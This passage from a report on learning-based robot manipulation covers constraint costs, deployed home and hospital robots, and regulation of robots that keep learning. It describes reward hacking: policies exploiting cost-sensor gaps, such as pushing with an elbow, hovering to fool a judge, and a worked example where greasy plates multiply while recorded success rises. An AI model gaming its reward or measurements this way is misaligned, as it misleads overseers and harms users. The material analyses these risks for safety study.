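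With only twelve pairs, a standard 95% interval around the correlation of 0.09 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a human operator scored the real attempts while the program scored the simulated ones. Differences in scoring could explain some of the gap between 0 and 53, but probably not all of it. In simulation, no model broke a rule in any crowded-table attempt, so either the simulated objects were too hard to topple or the check was too lenient.

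This is a serious problem when training with constraints in simulation. On the crowded-table task, the measured cost would have been zero throughout, so the multiplier would have stayed at zero and training would not have taught the policy to avoid toppling objects.

### The cost is also a specification

The best argument for constraints is that a few limits can cover many tasks. Writing "never press harder than 20 N" is much easier than defining a properly stacked brick, and the limit applies equally whether the arm flips bricks, shoves the table or does the task as intended. If the limit holds at every step, it bounds the harm from pressing too hard, however badly the reward is written.

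A constraint limits only the harms that someone listed. The cost in *SafeDojo* records whether the robot touches an obstacle but not how hard. *SafeVLA-Bench* has no rules for burns, spilled liquid or closeness to people. The written rewards that left out motor effort failed in the same way.

The cost measurement can also be wrong, and training can exploit the error. The Lagrangian method rewards a policy for lowering its measured cost, so a robot with a force sensor only in its wrist could score better by pushing with its elbow. Raising λ strengthens this incentive. If a network estimates the cost, the policy can exploit the network's errors in the same way. *SafeDojo* reports an average predicted cost of 0.101 at the end of training, below the limit of 0.2, but warns that this does not establish that the robot meets the intended limit in use.

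In *ShieldVLA*, the cost comes from a vision-language model that rates camera images for danger, adjusted to fit labels recording whether anything unsafe happened in each attempt. Tayal and Nambi report that versions with fewer than 8 billion parameters were unreliable in rare situations. Replacing the ratings with a plain collision signal cut the Franka arm's average cost from 3.5 to 1.2, but also its safe success rate from 45% to 25%. They have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

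A policy can also obey every limit while doing the wrong task. The simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera touched nothing, so no force limit would have stopped it. An arm told to open the middle drawer can open the upper one gently, without hitting anything. A limit on how far the upper drawer may move would prevent that, but someone would have to anticipate the mistake. A general rule against moving any other object would also forbid the harmless nudges that came with most successes in *CriticHack*.

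## What do homes and hospitals change?

In most of the tests described so far, researchers had a second way to check the result. A simulator stored the true position of each drawer, or someone stood by the arm and labelled each attempt. No simulator records the true state of a customer's kitchen, and a company with thousands of robots cannot have a researcher watch each one. Robots with learned behavior have nevertheless started working in homes and hospitals, mostly on narrow tasks and often with a person controlling part of the work.

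### Home robots and their operators

The US company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. The company had begun full production by May 2026 and planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reported that NEO was on sale but that an operator in a VR headset controlled it. Owners can book a 1X operator for any chore NEO doesn't know, which also helps the robot learn, according to The Robot Report. Probably few NEOs had reached homes by the end of November, when Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) still described 1X as ramping up.

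Tau Robotics has been sending humanoid robots into San Francisco homes for $30 an hour since late July 2026. Technicians in VR goggles supervise remotely and take over when a robot gets stuck. Chief executive Alexander Koch said in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robot doesn't know where to vacuum and that people mostly direct this. He expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029.

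X Square rents out a two-armed wheeled robot in Beijing and Shenzhen for 148 yuan (about $22) for three hours. The company had taken more than 400 orders by late May. In *China's X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen*, Hu (2026) describes a visit where the robot took about six minutes to arrange four books while a human safety supervisor stood by. Hu reports that the robot could not sweep or mop, but the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China's first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* lists sweeping among its jobs.

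The clearest figures on human control come from Weave Robotics, which builds laundry-folding robots for homes but took its measurements in a San Francisco laundromat. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the robots, which ran on the VLA model π0.6, worked autonomously 92% of the time. At that rate, a person would steer the robot for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day. Physical Intelligence (2026), which supplied the model, reports that adding Weave's data to pretraining halved interventions per load. Neither figure shows what share of garments the robots folded properly without help.

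Promotional videos seldom establish whether a robot is acting autonomously. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers. Three, all from the US company Figure, stated that the robot acted autonomously, while five had no statement either way.

### Hospital robots mostly carry things

Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm, delivers supplies, lab samples and medicines. Serve Robotics, which bought Moxi's maker, reports in its announcement *Welcoming Diligent Robotics* that the robot works in more than 25 US hospitals and has completed over 1.25 million deliveries. Much of a delivery is driving through corridors, so this total is weak evidence about manipulation.

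Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics, has been moving towards learned control. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported that the company was developing a single model for both moving through crowded spaces and precise manipulation. Diligent Robotics (2026) announced in August that it had begun rolling out Moxi 2.0, which has a world model that learns from the fleet's experience.

The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the electronics manufacturer Hon Hai (Foxconn) deployed a nursing robot called Nurabot in Taiwan after four months of tests in clinical settings. According to NVIDIA, which supplies the robot's computing hardware and simulation software, Nurabot trained in simulated copies of hospital wards and now delivers medicines and specimens. NVIDIA also says Nurabot cut nurses' workload by 30%, but this is a supplier's figure and doesn't measure whether deliveries were correct.

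Humanoids are at the trial stage. Robotics 24/7's *Omakase Robotics completes Japan’s first humanoid PoC at University of Tsukuba Hospital* describes a test of indirect medical tasks, which support care without treating the patient. The companies that ran the trial say the robot completed every planned item.

In 2025, a Johns Hopkins University team led by Axel Krieger published SRT-H, a system that controls a surgical robot's arms, in *Science Robotics*. In laboratory tests on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, it completed the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal every time. The system uses two networks trained by imitation, one that chooses the next step and expresses it in words and another that turns the words into movements. A dead organ doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing, so the result does not establish that the system could operate on a living patient.

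### What is known about their training

The descriptions of these robots reveal more about who supervises them than about how they learn.

| Robot | Place of work | Model and training | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | Homes, with deliveries planned for 2026 | Actions generated from a world model; role of reinforcement learning in chores unclear | Remote operators |
| Tau's humanoids | San Francisco homes | Imitation first, with plans to exceed human performance | Remote technicians |
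| X Square's robots | Homes in Beijing and Shenzhen | Company's own WALL-B model; training method unclear | Supervisor or cleaner in the home |
| Weave's folding robots | Laundromat | π0.6, a VLA model, adapted by imitation | Remote specialists |
| Moxi 2.0 | US hospitals | World model trained on fleet data; role of reinforcement learning unclear | Extent of remote control unclear |
| Nurabot | Taiwanese hospital | Training in simulated wards; learning method unclear | Extent of remote control unclear |
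| SRT-H | Laboratory | Imitation | Research team |

The label VLA does not fit all of them. 1X describes NEO as generating its actions from a world model, and X Square Robot contrasts WALL-B with modular VLA designs. Koch's remark about exceeding human performance suggests a later stage of reinforcement learning at Tau but does not establish it. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Diligent Begins Rolling Out Moxi 2.0 Delivery Robot for Hospitals* repeats the maker's statement that the model improves with every deployment. That improvement could come from reinforcement learning or from retraining the world model on new recordings.

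Robots trained with reinforcement learning have been tested in homes. Amin and colleagues ran π*0.6, which learns partly from success labels, in a home it had not seen before, where it folded unfamiliar laundry for more than two hours without interruption. Figure used reinforcement learning in simulation to train the part of its Helix 02 system that controls balance and whole-body movement. *Introducing Helix 02* presents a four-minute run in which the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without help. A reward for balance can also be wrong, but a robot that exploited it would be more likely to walk oddly than to put away a dirty plate as clean.

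### Results that a picture does not show

The people who judged the hovering hand could not see depth, and white lines in the scene solved the problem. No similar visual cue reveals bacteria on a kitchen counter. A counter wiped with a dirty cloth can look the same as a disinfected one, so a judge that sees only the picture has to give both the same reward. If wiping with the dirty cloth is quicker, a reward that also favours speed will favour doing so.

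Food on a plate poses a milder version of the problem. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) list dried and fresh food residue among the differences that household robots haven't yet shown they can handle. They judge laundry folding and tidying to be the household tasks closest to real-world use. A camera can capture most of the result of both tasks, but not whether a folded shirt is still damp.

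A hospital can measure some hidden outcomes directly. Scanning a barcode identifies a packet of medicine more reliably than checking its colour, but it does not confirm that the packet holds the right tablets or that the right patient swallowed them. If a robot were rewarded when its storage compartment opened at the correct ward, the delivery would count as complete even if someone removed another patient's medicine.

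Pain is even harder to detect. A patient can report it, but may be asleep, confused or reluctant to complain. Force sensors help only partly, because the same push can be harmless on a healthy shoulder and painful on an injured one. Privacy measures can also remove evidence of pain. The Robot Report mentions that NEO can blur the faces of people around it, so anyone who later labelled the blurred footage would not see a person wince.

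Tau currently excludes anything involving medication from its robots' work, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, and X Square's robot service leaves deep disinfection to the human cleaner. These limits reduce the number of results that would have to be checked by camera, though the companies may have set them for other reasons.

### A detector with a blind spot

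Suppose a home robot succeeds in 90% of its attempts. Its success detector accepts 95% of the successes and 20% of the failures. These numbers are invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 attempts, the detector accepts 855 successes and 20 failures, so the share of failures among the recorded successes is

20 / (855 + 20) ≈ 2.3%.

The next round of training may well improve the robot, but it will also reinforce the 20 accepted failures along with the successes, and these failures are unlikely to be a random selection. Suppose they are all of one kind, such as plates that look clean but are greasy, and that the detector always accepts this kind and rejects all other failures. Suppose also that each round of training makes the policy reproduce the accepted attempts in exactly the proportions in which they occurred.

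| Rounds of training | Real successes | Greasy plates | Other failures | Attempts the detector accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 0% | 95.2% |
| 50 | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | 96.1% |

The first round removes the failures that the detector can detect. After that, greasy plates become more common because the detector accepts all of them but only 95% of the clean ones. The recorded success rate keeps rising while the true rate falls.

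Fifty rounds is far more than the two π*0.6 went through in the shirt-folding experiment, and mixing in older data would slow the change. But a fleet that learns for years has no fixed number of rounds.

Someone could catch the fault by touching the plates. After the first round, checking 130 randomly chosen recorded successes would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one greasy plate. Watching videos of the same 130 attempts might reveal nothing, because viewers would miss the same grease that the detector missed.

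### When the operator finishes the job

Remote operators protect customers from bad results, but their corrections can also make the record of the robot's performance inaccurate. A human operator can step in to neaten the last stage of a fold by Weave's home robot, Isaac 0, as New Atlas shows in a series of pictures. If a success detector checks only the finished shirt, it will count the attempt as a success, and training may reinforce the robot's crooked folding from before the operator stepped in.

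Luo and colleagues warned of a similar effect when operators repeatedly finished tasks for robots during training. The usual precaution is to record who was in control at each moment. An engineer could then count a takeover as evidence that the robot's preceding actions were going wrong, and treat the operator's movements as a demonstration. The label still depends on the operator's judgement, since one operator may step in at the first wrinkle and another only when the shirt is about to fall off the table.

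The same takeovers are also a likely source of labelled failures, which are otherwise rare in data from home robots. Physical Intelligence says another customer, the warehouse robot company Ultra, uses interventions to generate data for the next version of its model. But operators take over only when they see a problem, so failures that nobody notices, such as the greasy plates, would enter the data as successes.

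### Practice with people and breakable things nearby

Reinforcement learning requires a robot to try actions that may fail. The shirt-folding experiment took 1,200 attempts, and a badly folded shirt does no damage. If a robot practised unloading glasses that many times and broke one in a hundred, it would break 12. A laboratory can tolerate that loss, but a customer might not, and the same failure rate would be unacceptable for a robot that helps patients out of bed. Peng and colleagues conclude that because physical damage is costly and hard to reverse, robots cannot learn safe manipulation mainly from large numbers of real failures.

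Homes also put people within reach of the robot. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids are heavy, can fall over, and may thrash around while getting up. Their grippers can pinch someone who tries to lift them.

Stopping the motors is not always safe. If a technician puts a Tau robot into safety mode, it lies down, presumably because a walking robot would topple without power. A robot holding a pan of hot oil or supporting a patient's weight could not safely lie down either. The right emergency action depends on the task, so someone has to specify it, and that specification can also be wrong.

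Variety adds to the difficulty. Rivière and Denain identify adapting to new objects and surroundings as the main obstacle for household robots, since owners will not want to retrain a robot each time they buy new pans. Reward models face the same obstacle. Robometer failed to recognise success on an unfamiliar benchmark, which suggests that a reward model tested in ten kitchens may misjudge a robot's performance in an eleventh, and the owner would have no easy way of knowing.

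### What each remedy needs

The remedies in the previous sections all depend on information about what happened. The table shows how much of this information each setting provides. Entries marked "inferred" are based on the nature of the setting rather than on a published measurement.

| Requirement | Remedies that use it | Homes | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state of the scene | Ground-truth rewards, re-rendering with objects put back | Not available on the job (inferred) | Not available on the job (inferred); NVIDIA describes simulated wards for training |
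| Labelled failures by the robot's own policy | Retraining judges and world models, checking a judge before training | Partly: takeovers can reveal noticed failures (inferred from Physical Intelligence's account of work in businesses) | Diligent Robotics collects fleet experience; quality of failure labels unclear |
| A person watching | Success labels, comparisons, takeovers | Yes for now, in the services that CBS News and Hu describe | Staff are nearby but busy with other work (inferred) |
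| Demonstrations | Imitation, added imitation losses, KL penalties | Yes: The Robot Report describes operators guiding NEO through new chores | Yes for surgery in the laboratory, as SRT-H shows; unclear for deliveries |
| A measurable cost | Constraints, safety filters | Force and speed, yes; hygiene, rarely (inferred) | Force and speed, yes; pain, only in part (inferred) |

The entries for people watching could change soonest. Bamboo Works' *X Square Robot’s new model tackles home-based robot challenges* reports that X Square also expects human intervention to decline as its model improves. If the companies withdraw their operators because the recorded success rate is high enough, they will lose their best independent check on that rate just as they start relying on it.

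Hospitals have an advantage in the second row because they already keep records of medicines, samples and injuries, independently of any robot's camera. Matching these records to individual robot attempts would provide labels that a policy could not easily influence. Large numbers of deliveries could then be used to measure rare errors. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one delivery in 10,000 goes wrong takes about 30,000 checked deliveries without an error. Moxi's fleet has made about 40 times that many deliveries, so the difficulty is checking the outcomes.

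### Rules for a robot that keeps learning

A robot can keep learning after it is sold in two ways. Its policy can change while it works in someone's home, or its maker can collect data from many robots, train a new version and send it out as an update. The maker can test an update before releasing it, but a policy that changes in the home may never be tested again. The law treats both as changes to an approved product, but most of the rules date from before VLA models were on the market.

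The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is the most explicit about physical machines. It replaces the older Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation also sets three requirements for the control system:

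- It must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times in order to keep it safe.

An outside body has to assess any safety function that relies on self-evolving machine learning, such as a learned system that detects people and stops the arm. This requirement does not automatically cover the policy that folds the laundry.

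The ban on acting beyond the defined task comes close to a legal rule against reward hacking, but its effect depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. If the task is "opening drawers", a robot that opens the wrong drawer is still within it. The regulation also may not cover every home robot, because it excludes many household appliances that fall under the EU's electrical and radio equipment laws.

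The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. A success detector whose mistakes become training data could create this kind of feedback. If developers describe planned changes in advance, those changes do not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. The Act's duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

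In the United States, the rules depend on what a robot is for. A system that performs surgery is a medical device and needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A December 2022 law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Other changes need a new application if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

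A robot that only carries supplies probably falls outside this system, because it does not diagnose or treat anyone. Ordinary home robots need no federal approval before sale, but manufacturers must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, came out nine years before RT-2. The standard covers robots that serve people at home but excludes medical robots.

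None of these rules removes the need for an independent measurement. A manufacturer could promise in a change control plan that every update will keep the success rate above 95%. If it measured that rate with the detector from the greasy-plate illustration, every update after the first round of training would pass.

### No reports from the field

No one seems to have published a case of reward hacking by a manipulation robot working in a home or hospital. Robots trained only by imitation have no reward to exploit, so the lack of reports about them is expected. It is not evidence of how a policy trained on a learned reward model would behave in the same setting.

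Too little is public to draw a conclusion about robots that do learn from rewards. It is unclear how many there are, and operators may correct a shortcut before it affects the customer. A customer who found a greasy plate in the cupboard would probably assume the robot was clumsy. To establish reward hacking, an engineer would also need training records showing that the behaviour had earned reward and become more common. The company that holds those records has little commercial reason to publish them.
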